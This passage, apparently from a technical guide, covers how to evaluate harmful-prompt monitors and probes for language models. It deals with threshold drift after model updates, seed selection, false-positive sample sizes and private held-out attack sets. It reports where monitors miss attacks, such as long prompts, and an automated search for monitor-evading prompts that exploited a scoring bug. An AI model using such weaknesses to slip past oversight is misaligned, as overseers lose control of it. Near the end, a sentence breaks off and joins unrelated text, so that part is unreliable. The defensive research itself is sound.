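The validation data covered only ordinary harmless prompts and short attacks, two of the nine types in the test. For these two types, raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as each percentage point cut from the false-positive rate adds fewer than 10 percentage points to the rate of missed attacks. The validation error doesn't measure how raising the threshold affects results on long prompts or multi-turn conversations.

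The weights strongly affect which monitor looks best. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, saw extremely high miss rates, changed the weight to 5, and published both sets of results. The change moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, from eighth place to first, and the plain attention probe from third to ninth. With a weight of 1, that probe had an overall error of only 0.94% although it missed 92% of attacks in long prompts. A weighted mean error can be low even when a monitor fails almost completely on one family, which is another reason to set a minimum for each. Developers should also fix the weights before they see any test results, so that they don't fit the weights to the test as well.

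#### Choosing between random seeds

The researchers trained each design 100 times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights, and kept the run with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of only 0.003 (0.3 percentage points) across the designs, compared with a typical run. Architecture mattered far more: the typical run of the best design had a test error 0.039 lower than that of the linear probe with mean pooling, 13 times the median gain from selecting a seed. The linear probe's training settings suited it poorly, which probably exaggerates this gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

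Validation often failed to identify the best run. For one design, the chosen run had a test error of 0.086, slightly worse than the typical run's 0.084. Averaged over ten designs, choosing by validation gave about a third of the improvement that choosing the best run on the test set would have given. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen run closer to the best one. It couldn't close the gap completely, because the best of 100 runs on any test set is ahead partly by luck.

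A developer can put some unfamiliar attack types in the validation set and others in the test set, which makes validation more varied while still allowing the test to measure transfer. For example, long prompts could go in validation and multi-turn attacks in the test. Scoring long prompts for validation should also take far less compute than training on them.

#### Automated search

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 designs automatically, and their results show how noise can mislead such a search. They think a large early improvement came partly from lucky seeds, and the resulting designs improved less on the test than the search's scores had suggested. They reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds, and they recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise.

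A search can exploit mistakes in the scoring as well as noise. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts that would get past a monitor, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

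Shire and Kim found that an update to the monitored model can multiply false alarms while hardly changing AUC. If scores shift down instead of up, the monitor misses more attacks. Suppose harmless texts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful texts' scores follow the same distribution but with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if a new source of text, or an update to the monitored model, moves every score by the same amount.

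| Change in every score | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 75% | 1% |
| Down by 1.5 | 0.983 | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| Up by 1.5 | 0.983 | 99% | 20% |

A downward shift is harder to notice after deployment. Users complain about false alarms, but hardly anyone reports an attack that got through.

#### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos studied what happens to a probe when a developer replaces the monitored model. The probes came from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, none of them trained as chat assistants. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning generated by R1, a stronger DeepSeek model.

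The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well after they were moved to a successor model. On XSTest, their AUCs were 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and the move changed these by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. A 30° turn alone would leave a probe with cos 30° = 87% of the distance between the two classes. On the distilled models, where the turns were 30° to 35°, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

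False alarms were less stable. OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. At the default threshold of 0.5 estimated probability of harm, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Yet AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, so a developer who checked only AUC after replacing the model would have missed the change in false alarms.

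#### From one dataset to another

A threshold chosen on XSTest also failed on OR-Bench, even though the model hadn't changed. Tsatsos set the threshold so that the probes caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, but they then caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. The threshold was too strict for the new data. Poor ranking can't explain the misses, because at the default threshold the same probes caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and flagged no more than 3% of ordinary instructions.

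Overfitting may be partly responsible. Tsatsos trained these probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and seems to have set the threshold on the same prompts. With so few prompts, a linear probe tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than it gives new ones, so a threshold based on those scores will be too high. The calibration texts therefore need to be separate from the training texts.

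Resetting a threshold doesn't necessarily require new attacks. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so a threshold that flags 1% of recent traffic has a false-positive rate close to 1%. In the hypothetical case where every score fell by 1.5, resetting the threshold this way would restore recall to 75%.

Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks prompts poorly, though. On the base models, the probes separated OR-Bench's harmful prompts from its harmless but harmful-sounding ones with an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.84. Any threshold that allowed most of the harmless prompts would miss many of the harmful ones. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

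### How many texts a test needs

A monitor that raises no false alarms on a test set may still raise many in use. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Zero false alarms in 3,000 harmless texts shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 false alarms per million texts. To show that the rate is probably below 0.01%, the developer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 texts.

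Published tests are often smaller than this for the types of text that matter most. Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 short harmless prompts in their test set but only 812 long ones. Their plain attention probe flagged none of the long ones, so its true false-positive rate on them could be as high as about 0.4%. All their published rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the test set apparently had only 61 of them. A classifier that flags none of 61 harmless conversations could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 5%.

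Thresholds are subject to the same kind of error. If a developer has 1,000 harmless texts and places the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true false-positive rate will average about 1%, but it could easily be as low as 0.5% or as high as 1.7%. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on a single text. Collecting more harmless texts reduces this error and is usually easier than collecting attacks.

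These calculations assume that the texts are independent. Three thousand prompts made from 30 templates contain much less information than 3,000 separate ones. A set of coding questions, however large, can't show how often a monitor flags medical records.

The formula also applies to whole attack families, but there it gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a monitor passes a minimum standard on all four held-out families, and that these are a random sample of the families it will meet. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 0.53, so the monitor could still fail on about half of all families. With 17 families and no failures, the limit is 16%. Testing more attacks per family would make each family's result more precise but wouldn't lower either limit.

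### The private final set

The private set should contain sources and attack families that appear nowhere else in the data, preferably newer attacks written by different people. Keeping it private matters most for guard models because their developers may have trained on public benchmarks. Young found large drops in accuracy on newly written prompts. Before running the test, the developer should write down the pass criteria, for example at least 50% recall on every attack family and a false alarm rate of at most 1% on every harmless source.

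Each time developers look at the result on the private set and change something, they are using that set for selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had this problem with their oracle method, so they limited each training method to 20 looks at the new domain and did not allow early stopping. They also mention adding random noise to the reported accuracy, a technique from privacy research that lets people reuse a test set more safely. For a final check on one monitor, it is simpler to use the private set only once.

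Information can leak from a test set without anyone training on it. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that researchers may have already used test results to decide which range of settings to search. This could happen with a monitor if its developer considered only layers that had worked well on the private attacks in a previous project.

Yu also objects to choosing different settings for each test domain, because a deployed model has to use the same settings everywhere. Fomin's results show how much this could inflate a probe's reported accuracy. On HarmBench, accuracy was 65% when the probe read activations just before the model's answer began and 43% when it read them at the end of the user's message. On LLMail, the corresponding figures were 29% and 71%. A deployed probe could use the better position for each dataset only if it were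 known in advance where each prompt came from. The outer loop can also select different settings in different rounds, but it chooses them without using the group held out for testing in that round.

Fixed held-out attacks, however carefully a developer separates them, do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

If the monitor fails the final test, the developer can move the private groups into the training data and repeat the whole procedure. The next version needs a new private set, so it makes sense to keep collecting attacks while the current monitor is in use.
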